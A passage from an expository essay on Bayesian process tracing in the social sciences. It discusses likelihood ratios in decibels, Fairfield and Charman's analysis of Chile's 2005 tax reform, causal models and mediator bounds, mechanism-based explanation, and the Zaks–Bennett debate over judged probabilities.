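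A strong clue can also leave a hypothesis improbable. The smoking gun in the table raises a hypothesis from 50 per cent to 95, but it would raise one that started at one in a thousand only to about 2 per cent. In Collier's table, passing such a test confirms a hypothesis, however improbable it was at the start.

Bennett kept the four names as labels for regions of the square. Fairfield and Charman see no need for them, because the likelihood ratio matters, not the region a clue falls in. I think the names are useful shorthand for what to look for next, as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements.

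### Choosing a rival to compare with

Fairfield and Charman advise comparing a hypothesis H with a specific rival rather than with "not H". Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. If A is innocent and the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is very surprising. It is not very surprising if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. "Someone other than A did it" covers both possibilities, so we can't judge how likely the glove was to turn up there until we specify which one we mean.

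They therefore ask for a list of specific hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover all the possibilities. Each hypothesis can still include more than one cause. "Mostly the certificate, with some help from her experience" and "mostly her experience, with some help from the certificate" exclude each other, although both involve the same two causes.

The political scientist Sherry Zaks has argued that the number of comparisons becomes unmanageable as the list of hypotheses gets longer. Bennett (2022) replies in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of the book, that each new hypothesis adds only one comparison per clue. For example, if a clue is ten times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, and twice as likely under the first as under the third, it must be five times as likely under the third as under the second.

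### Decibels

Multiplying long strings of ratios is awkward, and probabilities close to zero or one are hard to read because small differences can represent a lot of evidence. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes as much evidence as going from 50 to 91 per cent, since both increase the odds about tenfold.

Fairfield and Charman therefore measure evidence in decibels, following the statistician I. J. Good. The weight of a clue in favor of H₁ over H₂ is

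10 × log₁₀ [P(E | H₁, I) / P(E | H₂, I)].

A likelihood ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. Doubling the odds adds about 3 decibels. A negative weight favors the rival hypothesis. I. J. Good thought the smallest change in belief that a person could reliably put a number on was one decibel, which takes even odds to about 5 to 4.

In decibels, the posterior odds are the prior odds plus the weight of each clue, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Maria's email adds 13 decibels in favor of the certificate, and the early offer letter subtracts 10. The difference is 3 decibels, or odds of 2 to 1 as before.

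The scale also makes examples easier to compare. Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with evidence that has a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, a ratio of 4. This raises the probability of the hypothesis from his prior of 40 per cent to 73 per cent, but the evidence amounts to only 6 decibels, which Fairfield and Charman think is too little for a smoking gun. They would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, which in sound is the difference between a quiet bedroom and an ordinary conversation.

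They argue that the scale suits human judgement because we perceive loudness, brightness and pressure in proportions. That is a good reason to prefer ratios to differences, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a politician's remark deserves 20 decibels or 30. Bennett, who favors the scale, has found that students need considerable practice to translate between decibels, odds and percentages.

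### When clues depend on one another

Adding weights can go badly wrong if the clues are related. The probability of finding two clues together is

P(E₁, E₂ | H, I) = P(E₁ | H, I) × P(E₂ | E₁, H, I).

The second factor is the probability of the second clue given both the hypothesis and the first clue. If we ignore the first clue when estimating this probability, we may count the same information twice.

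Suppose a minister tells us that the president's speech changed the vote in congress. We think she would say this with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.06 if it were not, so her statement is worth 10 decibels. Her deputy tells us the same thing. His statement would also have been worth 10 decibels if we had heard it first, but the two talk every day. Once we have heard the minister, we might expect the deputy to agree with probability 0.9 if the story is true and 0.6 if it is false, so his statement adds less than 2 decibels. Together, the two statements favor the story by about 15 to 1, whereas counting 10 decibels for each would have given 100 to 1.

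Dependence between clues can also make the second one stronger. If the government had made the story up and begun repeating it, the opposition would have a strong reason to deny it. Confirmation from an opposition politician who has heard the government's version may deserve more weight than confirmation from one who hasn't.

Two clues are dependent in this sense if learning one changes how much we should expect the other, even if neither caused the other. Fairfield and Charman imagine hearing a story in an interview in December 2005, then finding the same story in a newspaper article from that May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but it makes finding the article less surprising, since the informant may have read it. The usual advice to seek independent sources is therefore sensible but incomplete, because whether two sources are independent can depend on which hypothesis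 is true.

Decibels always add correctly if we weigh each clue given the clues already counted. Fairfield and Charman admit that this can be extremely difficult in qualitative research, because clues may be connected in several ways at once. They suggest leaving the most decisive clues until last. Otherwise the researcher has to imagine a world where a hypothesis is true despite a clue it makes nearly impossible, and then judge how likely the next clue would be in that world.

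### Why Chile's right gave up a tax subsidy

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, an appendix to their article, Fairfield and Charman (2017) apply all this to a reform that Fairfield had already studied. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy for owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5 per cent of the population. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and had long defended the subsidy, but voted to abolish it.

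There was a presidential campaign that year, and Chile's Catholic bishops had made inequality a prominent issue. Lavín, the right's candidate, blamed it on the governing center-left. President Lagos replied by challenging the right to help him abolish the subsidy within 24 hours. Fairfield's explanation is that this appeal to fairness, in a close race, made the right afraid of losing votes if it refused. The appendix compares it with three rivals:

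- Institutions: Chile's stable party system encouraged the parties to cooperate.
- Core constituency: the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, because a 1998 reform had closed the subsidy to newcomers and existing owners had been selling their shares.
- Median voter: electoral competition always pushes parties towards policies that benefit the typical voter, so the president's appeal made no difference.

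The next table shows the weight of each clue, in decibels, in favor of the equity appeal over each rival.

| Clue | Over institutions | Over core constituency | Over median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The center-left considered abolition in several earlier reforms but dropped it because the right resisted | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| 2. Lagos and a finance official said that his exchange with Lavín had forced the right to agree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
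| 3. A finance ministry informant described failed attempts, after 2001, to reach a deal with business | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| 4. A technical adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 5. A newspaper close to the right reported that Lavín's advisers saw the bill as a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 6. A right-wing deputy said that his side had accepted the bill to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
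| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

Clue 1 shows why the rivals need separate treatment. Fairfield and Charman give it a probability of 20 per cent under the equity appeal, because the center-left might easily have had other priorities in those years. They give it 0.02 per cent under the institutions hypothesis, since the institutions were the same in the 1990s and should have produced agreement then too. They give it 10 per cent under the core-constituency hypothesis, because the right's supporters could well have lost interest in the subsidy by 2005, but that hypothesis gives no particular reason to expect the change that year. If we lump the three rivals together with equal priors as "not the equity appeal", the clue's average probability is about 3 per cent, which doesn't match its probability under any of them.

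Clue 2 gets only 10 decibels, although it seems to be direct testimony for the hypothesis. Fairfield and Charman count as evidence the fact that these two people made the claim, not the claim itself. The story makes the government look good and the right look bad, so officials might have told it even if it were false. The clue keeps some weight because Fairfield trusted her informants. The appendix treats the two statements as a single clue because a president and his finance officials would have discussed the matter with each other.

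The adviser's remark in clue 4 provides 30 decibels of evidence against two of the rival explanations but none against the third, in which the party always follows the typical voter. Such a party would fear losing votes just as much as one that a president had cornered.

The deputy's admission in clue 6 is embarrassing, and Fairfield and Charman give it a probability of only 5 per cent even if the equity appeal is the right explanation. But they put it at about 0.005 per cent under each rival explanation, so it works as a smoking gun. Another deputy said that Lavín had agreed with the proposal and the right had supported him. We would expect to hear that whichever explanation were true, so it has practically no weight.

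If each hypothesis starts with a prior of 25 per cent, the six clues make the equity appeal practically certain. The closest rival, the median-voter hypothesis, ends with a probability of about three in a trillion. Fairfield and Charman also imagine a highly skeptical reader who starts 50 decibels against the equity appeal, with a prior of 0.0003 per cent. After the first four clues this reader is 97 per cent confident in it, and after all six the odds are about 3 million to 1 in its favour.

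### How much the numbers can bear

The figure of three in a trillion assumes that exactly one of the four hypotheses is true, so it isn't the chance that Fairfield is wrong. If we think there is even a 1 per cent chance that the truth lies outside the list, we can't be more than 99 per cent confident in anything on it, however many decibels the clues add up to. This is the same weakness as the missing suspect in "Silver Blaze". For example, the appeal might have worked only because the right's supporters had already sold many of their shares. Fairfield and Charman recognize this possibility and say it would need a further, more complicated hypothesis.

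The weights are also rougher than the totals make them look. Fairfield and Charman first judged each clue's probability under the hypothesis that fitted it best, giving figures from 3 to 60 per cent. They then chose a weight in decibels and mostly used it to calculate the tiny probabilities under the rival hypotheses. This is sensible, because nobody has a feel for the difference between 0.005 and 0.0005 per cent, but it means the tiny probabilities don't independently support the weights. Nine of the eighteen weights in the table are exactly 30, the figure they had chosen for evidence that discriminates strongly. If they had chosen 20 instead, the total against the institutions hypothesis would have fallen from 156 to 116, a ten-thousandfold change in the odds.

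In one test of this, they cut the likelihood ratios of most clues by a factor of 50, so that a thousand-to-one clue becomes a twenty-to-one clue, and treat the government's statements as only twice as likely under the equity appeal. Even then, a reader who starts with equal priors ends up favoring the equity appeal over its closest rival by about 10,000 to 1. The skeptical reader starts 50 decibels against the equity appeal and moves only about 40 toward it, so she still prefers the median-voter explanation by about 9 to 1, unless she also had strong doubts about that explanation from the start. I think the case for the equity appeal is therefore strong for anyone who began with an open mind and accepts the list of hypotheses, but the evidence doesn't overwhelm every prior, although the main calculation implies that it does.

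Fairfield and Charman then judged the clues again with the deputy's admission first, since the order should make no difference. This second check was less reassuring. They would have accepted a discrepancy of about a factor of two, but on the first attempt the results for some hypotheses differed by several orders of magnitude. They went back and forth between the two orderings, adjusting the numbers until the results agreed. This is a good way to find inconsistencies in one's own thinking, but the final agreement is not independent confirmation, particularly as they kept most of the likelihood ratios roughly the same in both versions.

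### What the exercise is good for

The strongest evidence for the method is a comparison with Fairfield's own earlier work. In 2013 she analyzed the same reform using the four tests, and treated the government's statements in clue 2 as strong support for her explanation and the earlier failures in clues 1 and 3 as weak support. The Bayesian version reversed this ranking. Clue 2 became the weakest overall, while clues 1 and 3 each received between 26 and 30 decibels against every rival, except that clue 1 received 3 decibels against the core-constituency hypothesis.

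Fairfield and Charman attribute the change to having to name the rival explanations. To write down the probability of a clue under a rival explanation, a researcher must imagine that the explanation is true and ask what she would then expect to find. This step is easy to skip when an informant has just repeated the researcher's own theory. The comparison covers only one case, reanalyzed by the scholar who first studied it, and it doesn't show that the new weights are better than the old ones. But the reason for the change is convincing on its own, and it has little to do with the exact numbers.

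They also argue that stating probabilities helps scholars see where they disagree. A reader who distrusts Lagos can cut clue 2 from 10 decibels to 3 and see that the conclusion hardly changes. A reader who thinks that right-wing politicians often invent stories about electoral pressure will want to change the weights of clues 4, 5 and 6, which would affect the conclusion a great deal. The two readers can then argue about how often politicians invent such stories instead of whether the case study is convincing in general.

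Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that there is no procedure for turning an interview into a number, whereas a physicist often has a theory of the instrument that fixes how probable each reading is. Stating a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve this, because the ends of the range are arbitrary too. The method is tractable only with fairly simple causal models. It also takes a lot of training. In their experience, a day or two of intensive workshops is not enough, and students' reasoning may get worse before it improves. The appendix on this one reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well.

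The method seems to help least where researchers most want help. If all the clues strongly favor one explanation, readers can see that without arithmetic. If the clues conflict, researchers can keep track of them better with arithmetic than by intuition, but small changes in arbitrary numbers may then decide the result. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge both points. They don't think scholars should have to calculate probabilities for every case, and they warn that a long display of numbers can hide weak reasoning as easily as reveal it.

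Bennett expects most researchers to use Bayesian reasoning informally, or to work out the numbers for only one or a few clues. He would be surprised if anyone published a full calculation for all the evidence in a case. Alan Jacobs, writing in the same symposium, wants a more formal approach. He agrees that the probabilities are subjective but objects that Fairfield and Charman derive them almost entirely informally. He proposes that researchers first write down a formal model of how they think the causes work, then use it to calculate the probability of each clue. The model would be just as subjective, but readers could see the beliefs behind each number, and the numbers would at least be consistent with one another.

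## Causal models and mechanisms as the basis of inference

Jacobs's objection starts from the point that a newspaper report of street protests can't help a historian explain why a government fell unless she has some idea, from outside the case, of how protests bring governments down. Humphreys and Jacobs (2023), in the introduction to *Integrated Inferences*, complain that earlier writers on process tracing sorted clues by weight without explaining where the weight comes from. They propose using a causal model, a written statement of which events can affect which others and how often they do.

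Other methodologists prefer to describe a mechanism, meaning the people and actions through which the cause led to the outcome, and then look for evidence of each part. They use fewer numbers and want more detail, but they also assume that nobody can interpret a clue without first saying how the cause works.

### Four types of case

Suppose an authoritarian regime collapsed after an economic crisis, and we want to know whether the crisis was the reason. Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in the supplementary materials to *Mixing Methods*, sort regimes by what would happen to them with a crisis and without one. If a regime can only collapse or survive, there are four types:

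| Type | With a crisis | Without a crisis | What the crisis does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Survives | Collapses | Prevents the collapse |
| b | Collapses | Survives | Produces the collapse |
| c | Survives | Survives | Nothing: the regime never collapses |
| d | Collapses | Collapses | Nothing: the regime collapses regardless |

We can't observe a regime's type, because we never see the same regime both with a crisis and without one. But if a regime had a crisis and collapsed, we can rule out types a and c, since both would have survived. To determine whether the crisis caused the collapse, we then have to determine whether the regime is type b or type d.

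A useful clue is one that is more probable in one of these two types than in the other. Suppose we start at even odds, and the clue is a newspaper report of mass protests, with a probability of 0.9 in type b and 0.5 in type d. If we find the report, the probability that the crisis produced the collapse is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64.

If we search the archives properly and find nothing, it is

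(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17.

The report is therefore a hoop test, though not a strict one.

The starting odds can come from other cases. Suppose either all authoritarian regimes are type b, or half are type c and half type d, and we think these two possibilities equally likely. Crises strike half of all regimes at random. We look at two regimes and find that one had a crisis and collapsed, while the other had no crisis and survived. This result has a probability of 1/2 if every regime is type b and 1/8 otherwise, so the probability that they are all type b rises from 1/2 to 4/5. Now a third regime has a crisis and collapses. Without the first two cases, we would put the probability that the crisis caused the collapse at 67 per cent. With them, we put it at 89 per cent. We can then update this figure using clues from inside the third case, so the same calculation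 includes both comparison between cases and evidence from within one case.

### Deriving a clue's probability from a graph

So far, 0.9 and 0.5 are only guesses. Humphreys and Jacobs want to derive such figures from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one event to another means that the first may directly affect the second. In our example, one arrow runs from the crisis to protests, another from protests to collapse, and a third from protests to the newspaper report. We then add assumptions about countries in general:

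- Protests never break out without a crisis. A crisis sets them off in half of all countries.
- Half of all regimes fall if there are protests and survive if there aren't. A quarter fall either way, and a quarter survive either way.
- Newspapers report mass protests with a probability of 0.9 if they happened and 0.1 if they didn't.

If these are independent, we can calculate what we previously guessed. For the crisis to produce the collapse, it must set off protests and the regime must be one that falls only to protests. The probability of both is ½ × ½, or ¼. The probability that a regime falls regardless is also ¼, so a regime that had a crisis and collapsed is equally likely to be type b or type d. In type b the protests must have happened, so the probability of the report is 0.9. In type d they happened half the time, so the probability of the report is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

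The advantage is clearest when someone disputes an assumption. Suppose a critic thinks that crises set off protests in nine countries out of ten. Type b then has a probability of 0.45 against 0.25 for type d, so the crisis explanation starts at 64 per cent instead of 50. But protests are also common in regimes that would have fallen anyway, so the report's probability in type d rises to 0.82. Finding the report raises the probability of the crisis explanation only from 64 per cent to 66, while not finding it lowers the probability to 50. One change in the model altered both the starting odds and the weight of the clue. A researcher choosing both by intuition could easily have changed one and forgotten the other.

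*Process Tracing with Causal Models*, a chapter of the book, gives the general procedure. The researcher lists every possible combination of types, assigns each a probability, and rules out the combinations that the evidence contradicts. The researcher then calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to combinations in which the answer to the causal question is yes. A chain of three yes-or-no events has 32 combinations but can produce only eight patterns of evidence, so many combinations fit the same evidence. The list grows quickly when events have more direct causes, because an event with two has 16 types and an event with three has 256.

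A graph can also show that a clue is useless. If we have film of the protests, the newspaper report adds nothing, because it bears on the collapse only as evidence of whether there were protests. *Clue Selection as a Decision Problem*, another chapter, gives the example of a butler suspected of a crime. His lack of a motive is evidence of his innocence, unless we already know that he had no opportunity.

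### What the model must assume

The arrows in a causal model don't show whether an effect is positive or negative. Humphreys and Jacobs illustrate this in their teaching slides, *Causal models for qualitative and mixed methods inference*, with Malawi, which became a democracy in 1994 despite high inequality. Suppose we want to know whether inequality helped cause the transition, and we learn that there was mass mobilization. If inequality usually creates grievances that bring people onto the streets, and frightened autocrats then make concessions, the mobilization supports the hypothesis that inequality helped. Under another theory with the same arrows, poverty makes it hard to organize, and protest provokes repression. Inequality would then help democracy by keeping people at home, and the same mobilization would count against the hypothesis.

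The slides also include a model with three clues: an intermediate step, another possible cause of the outcome, and a later consequence of the outcome. If positive and negative effects are equally likely, the probability that the cause produced the outcome is 0.25 both before any clues are observed and after all three are found. Once the model excludes negative effects and adds an assumption about the later consequence, finding the intermediate step raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.25, and finding the other cause lowers it to 0.15.

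Our crisis example makes further assumptions that a historian might reject. One is that crises bring down regimes only through protests. If unpaid soldiers sometimes mutiny, the crisis could have caused the collapse without any protests, and an empty archive would be weaker evidence against it. Another is that crises are no more common in regimes that were going to fall anyway. If they are twice as common in those regimes, perhaps because corrupt governments ruin their economies and lose their allies, we start at odds of 1 to 2 that the crisis caused the collapse. Finding the report then raises the probability only to 47 per cent.

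Researchers can also model their uncertainty about how likely a clue is. Humphreys and Jacobs consider a clue that has a probability of 0.1 in type d and a probability anywhere from zero to one, averaging 0.5, in type b. If the two types start out equally likely, finding the clue makes type b five times as likely as type d. It also raises our estimate of the clue's probability in type b from 0.5 to about 0.64. The same observation makes us more confident in the cause and more confident that this kind of clue accompanies it. The second gain needs some caution because it depends partly on the first, and one case gives no independent check on either.

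Humphreys and Jacobs take their assumptions about democracy from the literature and suggest formal theory and expert surveys as other sources. They warn that we can't learn how often inequality causes mobilization just by counting the unequal countries where mobilization occurred. Experiments would be better where possible, but even perfect experiments leave a surprising amount unknown.

### How little an intermediate event may settle

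*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann received it and is healthy. The probability of causation is the probability that she would not have been healthy without it. As with Maria and the job-training lottery, the averages give only a range, from one half if the medicine harms nobody to one if it helps two thirds of children and harms the other third.

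Process tracers would look for intermediate events, which Dawid and colleagues call mediators. To give the method its best chance, suppose that the medicine affects health only through a single chain of events. Experiments have told us exactly how each event affects the next, all the links are equally strong, nothing outside the chain confuses the picture, and we have checked that every event happened in Ann's case. The probability that the medicine made her healthy is then the product of the probabilities for the separate links. Their formula gives these minimum values:

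| Number of links | Lowest probability for each link | Lowest probability for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.9945 | 0.58 |

Even with infinitely many links, the lower bound stays at about 0.58 and the upper bound at 1. Short links are easier to believe than long ones, as Mahoney hoped, but there are more of them, and the small doubts about each combine to almost the same total.

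A single well-chosen intermediate event can be more informative than an endless chain of them. Suppose children can get a medicine only by prescription, half of those with a prescription take it, and everyone who takes it is healthy. A third of children who don't take it are healthy anyway. If Ann took the medicine, then without the prescription she would have had a one-third chance of being healthy, so the probability that she is healthy because of the prescription is exactly two thirds. Dawid and colleagues prove that, given the same overall percentages, no evidence about intermediate events could raise the lower bound further. If Ann never took the medicine, the probability is zero. Intermediate events can therefore serve as hoop tests, but in general they can't be smoking guns.

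This only seems to contradict Mahoney's smoking-gun test for a necessary cause, in which the cause was necessary for an intermediate event and that event was necessary for the outcome. The outcome then never happens without the cause, so complete data on causes and outcomes would settle the question without evidence about the intermediate event. The test is still useful to historians, who seldom have such data and may find the generalizations about each step easier to establish than one linking the cause directly to the outcome.

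Where in the chain we look also matters. Dawid and colleagues imagine 121 dominoes in a row, in which the fall of one raises the next one's chance of falling from 0.005 to 0.995. If somebody knocked over the first and the last is down, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 0.46. Learning that the second domino fell hardly changes this, because we expected it to fall. Learning that the sixty-first fell raises the lower bound to just over one half, while learning that it is still standing drops the bound to zero. A researcher with time to check only one stage should usually choose one whose result she can't already predict.

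Background facts can be more informative than any intermediate event. Suppose two thirds of children have a condition that never clears up without the medicine, and the rest would be healthy without it. If Ann has the condition and is healthy after taking the medicine, the medicine is certainly the reason. The averages can still be the same as before, for example if the medicine cures half of the children with the condition and doesn't harm the children without it. So a historian may learn more from finding out what kind of regime collapsed than from documenting another step in its collapse.

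These results apply to events that either happened or didn't, and they require the whole effect to pass through the chain. *New Bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2017) shows that if part of the effect bypasses the intermediate event, accounting for that event can either raise or lower the upper bound. Extra assumptions can reduce a range to a single figure. If the medicine never harms anyone, the probability for Ann before we check any intermediate events is exactly one half, the bottom of the range. Humphreys and Jacobs often rule out negative effects in this way, and their precise answers depend on that assumption.

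### Mechanisms as parts and activities

Humphreys and Jacobs concede that turning interviews and documents into entries on a graph loses some of what makes qualitative research valuable. The political scientists Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen think an explanation should keep much more of the detail. They see a mechanism as a system of interlocking parts that transmits force from a cause to an outcome. Each part consists of an entity, such as a party or a ministry, and an activity, such as voting or paying a bribe.

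Beach and Pedersen criticize Tannenwald's work on the nuclear taboo for saying too little about how the taboo worked. She wrote that leaders' moral convictions and public opinion constrained the use of nuclear weapons. They argue that she identifies intermediate factors this way without showing how they shaped anyone's decision.

Wang illustrates their approach with a simplified account of how a campaign might have brought free health care to Ghana. The campaign leads civil society groups to coordinate their advocacy. The public learns about the shortcomings of the existing system and demands free care, officials begin to support the idea, and the government changes its policies. Researchers can use each part of this account to decide where to look for evidence. Surveys could show what the public knew, records of town hall meetings could show what people demanded, and private statements could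 show when officials changed their minds.

Beach and Pedersen (2013), in *Process-Tracing Methods*, distinguish three uses of the method. In theory-testing, the researcher has a proposed mechanism, often for a correlation across many cases, and checks whether it operated in one of them. In theory-building, she suspects that two things are connected but doesn't know how, so she gathers evidence widely and works out a mechanism that might apply elsewhere. In explaining-outcome process tracing, she wants a full account of one puzzling event, including the features that make it unusual. For example, an explanation of why Ghana got free health care might need to include the president's personality, which a test of a theory about campaigns could reasonably ignore.

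David Waldner, in a 2015 collection edited by Bennett and Checkel, combines causal graphs and mechanisms in what he calls a completeness standard. The researcher draws a causal graph whose events are together sufficient for the outcome. She then matches each event on the graph to an event in the case, identifies the mechanism behind every arrow, and rules out rival explanations.

This standard helps researchers find gaps in an explanation. In the Ghana example, public demand isn't sufficient for official support, because governments often ignore the public. The account is incomplete until it explains why these officials listened, perhaps because an election was close. But very few historical explanations could meet the standard in full, since researchers would need to know every condition that made the outcome inevitable. Meeting it also wouldn't show that the outcome depended on the cause,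 because a chain can be sufficient for an outcome that would have happened anyway. We could trace every step from crisis to protests to collapse in a type d regime and still be wrong to say that the regime would have survived without the crisis.

### Links inside links

The demand for completeness leads to the regress objection. King, Keohane and Verba warned that researchers could go on forever studying "causal steps between any two links in the chain of causal mechanisms". For example, there were radio broadcasts, listeners and conversations between the advocacy and the public's new awareness. We can ask how each broadcast persuaded each listener, and so on down to individual brain cells.

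Bennett (2010), in *Process Tracing and Causal Inference*, replies that researchers needn't study everything in equal detail, because some evidence discriminates between explanations much better than the rest. Researchers have no reason to trace the radio broadcasts if the radio informed the public under every rival explanation. But if one explanation is that the government already supported free care and paid for the broadcasts, they have good reason to find out who paid.

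Causal models allow a similar answer. An arrow can stand for a process that nobody has traced, as long as we have some idea of how often the first event causes the second. In an early draft of their work, *Qualitative Inference from Causal Models* (2017), Humphreys and Jacobs justify the use of clues with lower-level theories, which explain parts of the process in more detail. The regress stops when we reach a general belief that we and our critics accept. That is a sensible place to stop, but it depends on what people already believe rather than on evidence from the case.

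Both replies help researchers decide which links to examine, but not how to examine one. The philosopher Rosa Runhardt raised this problem in 2015, using Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War. Bakke found that schools and training camps appeared after foreign fighters arrived and before the use of radical tactics such as suicide bombing. Runhardt objected that this shows only that the camps existed, not that the tactics would have been different without them. She recommended comparing the war with similar ones in which no foreign fighters arrived.

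Wang agrees that such comparisons can help, but doubts that researchers will find wars similar enough. He also thinks Runhardt moves too quickly from what a causal claim means to what counts as evidence for it. Even if "the camps caused the bombings" means that there would have been no bombings without the camps, it doesn't follow that other wars are the only relevant evidence. But tracing the mechanism inside each link doesn't solve the problem, because each smaller link would have to be traced in the same way, so researchers need a way to test a link without breaking it into smaller ones.

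### Testing a link by the details of its outcome

Wang proposes looking closely at the outcome of the supposed cause. If X caused Y, and certain background assumptions hold, we should expect Y to have a particular feature, and to lack it if something else caused Y. The feature might be when an event happened, how long it took, what it consisted of or who took part. For example, the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues that very rapid institution-building suggests that an elite was in charge, because consulting the public takes time.

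The idea draws on the philosopher David Lewis's account of influence. If Billy had thrown a rock at a bottle a second later than he did, the bottle would have shattered a second later. If he had thrown it harder or from another angle, the glass would have broken differently. Because details of the effect depend on details of the cause, we can infer something about the throw from the broken glass.

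Wang's main example is the sociologist Vesla Weaver's 2007 study of why the United States adopted harsher crime laws between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver argues that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a new issue to regain control over racial policy, a strategy she calls "frontlash". One rival explanation is that crime was rising and politicians wanted to reduce it. Another is backlash, in which politicians responded to white voters' resentment of civil rights protests and riots.

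All three explanations predict that conservatives would push for tougher laws. The dispute is over whether a strategic plan, which nobody can observe directly, led to the bills conservatives promoted. Weaver uses three kinds of detail about those bills as evidence.

The first is the content of the legislation. Between 1965 and 1969, lawmakers introduced nearly 100 federal bills against rioting, although property crime was increasing most and crime was growing fastest in rural areas. The original plan for the Safe Streets Act of 1968 gave federal law enforcement grants directly to cities and local agencies serving more than 50,000 people. House Republicans amended it to give the money to the states, some of which still barred Black people from the state police.

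The second detail is that conservatives made crime a priority after the civil rights victories of the mid-1960s, although crime had been rising for nearly a decade. Nixon's campaign speeches in 1960 didn't feature it. Polls show that the public cared little about crime until 1966, after the first of the new laws had passed, so the politicians don't seem to have been following the voters.

The third is who promoted the bills. Senators such as John McClellan, Richard Russell and Strom Thurmond had opposed civil rights laws. Before 1964 they had argued that integration would cause crime, and afterwards they claimed that it had.

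The strength of these clues depends on which rival explanation we test. The anti-riot bills are surprising if politicians only wanted less crime, but they don't count much against backlash, because voters angry about riots would have welcomed them. Public anger is an unlikely reason for the change in the grants, since few voters can have known or cared whether money went to cities or states. But many Republicans wanted to shift power from Washington to the states for reasons unrelated to crime. Unless we can rule out that motive, the change is weaker evidence of a racial strategy than it first appears. The timing may also have a simpler explanation, because major urban riots began in 1964, soon after the Civil Rights Act passed.

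The identity of the senators is the most ambiguous of the three. They may have been following a plan to recover lost ground, or they may have long associated Black protest with crime and voted accordingly, without any new strategy. Letters or minutes in which they discussed using crime to win back the agenda would distinguish between these explanations much better than another list of their votes.

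Wang calls his solution partial. It depends on assumptions from outside the case as much as a causal graph does, because we need to know something about how racial strategies work to say what a bill that came from one would look like. Researchers who want to quantify the evidence can treat each feature of the bill as a clue with its own likelihood ratio.

The method can still reveal effects that researchers would miss if they only recorded whether each intermediate event happened. Rising crime and a national panic about riots might have produced a large federal crime bill in 1968 even if no one had planned anything. Weaver's evidence doesn't rule that out, but it is much stronger evidence that conservative politicians shaped what the bill contained, including who got the money.

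## Whether judged probabilities can be trusted

The crime bills Weaver cites support her account of a racial strategy only if such bills would have been unlikely without one, and the researcher has to judge how unlikely. A Bayesian would express that judgment as a number. Critics object that readers may mistake this made-up number for a measurement and trust the conclusion more than they should.

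Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, examined four claims that Bayesians had made for their method: it allows valid inference when researchers go back and forth between theory and evidence, the order in which they analyze the evidence makes no difference, it makes them engage with rival explanations, and it prevents confirmation bias and ad hoc hypotheses. She concluded that the method, as it stood, introduced more bias than it removed. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that many of her objections rested on misunderstandings of how the method works.

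Part of this dispute is about hypotheses that can be true together or that a researcher thinks of late, which the next section covers. The rest is about whether people can supply the probabilities.

### Claims and replies

The Bayesians are right that the order in which a researcher considers the clues makes no difference to the mathematics. Zaks asked why she should then ignore sequence when she writes up her case, and Bennett and colleagues replied that no one had told her to. The order of events can be strong evidence, and the narrative should normally follow it, but it need not follow the order in which she found the evidence. In practice, though, people may let the order in which they consider clues affect their judgments, as Fairfield and Charman found when they weighed their own Chilean clues in two different orders.

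Bennett and colleagues make a similar argument about confirmation bias, which often takes the form of asking only how well the evidence fits one's favorite hypothesis. They say that Bayesian reasoning, correctly applied, rules this out automatically, because nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without a second hypothesis. This is true and useful, but a researcher can name the rival, imagine in good faith a world where it holds, and still be too generous to her own side. If she thinks each of ten clues is five times as likely under her hypothesis as under the rival, when a neutral reader would say one and a half times, her final odds will be about 170,000 times too high, and she won't be able to detect the error from the arithmetic.

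Bayesians also say that their method discourages elaborate stories built to fit whatever evidence turned up. A complicated hypothesis starts with a lower prior probability, called an Occam penalty, and has to compensate by predicting the evidence better. Zaks objected that nobody has shown that simpler explanations of politics tend to be right, and she asked how much extra explanatory power is enough. According to Bennett and colleagues, the penalty defeats a complicated hypothesis only if its complications explain too little. A hypothesis that starts out a tenth as probable as its rival, but makes the evidence a hundred times as likely, ends up ten times as probable. This answers the objection in principle, but in a qualitative study the researcher has to choose the size of the penalty, and Bennett and colleagues concede that there is no fixed rule for choosing it.

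Zaks also complained that the approach "lacks any mechanism to enforce the recommendations", and she called for a moratorium on teaching it until someone showed that social scientists could use it reliably. Bennett and colleagues replied that no method has a way to enforce its rules, and that nobody has demanded such proof of any other method, including the good data gathering, analysis and writing that she recommended instead. They quoted Jaynes's remark that a carpenter with a fancy new power tool may turn out more precise work or cut off his thumb.

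Fairfield and Charman are right that their critic asks more of their method than of others. Still, the trouble they have had teaching it is a good reason to want evidence that trained researchers can use it without serious mistakes, though not a reason to withhold it.

### A murder with two suspects

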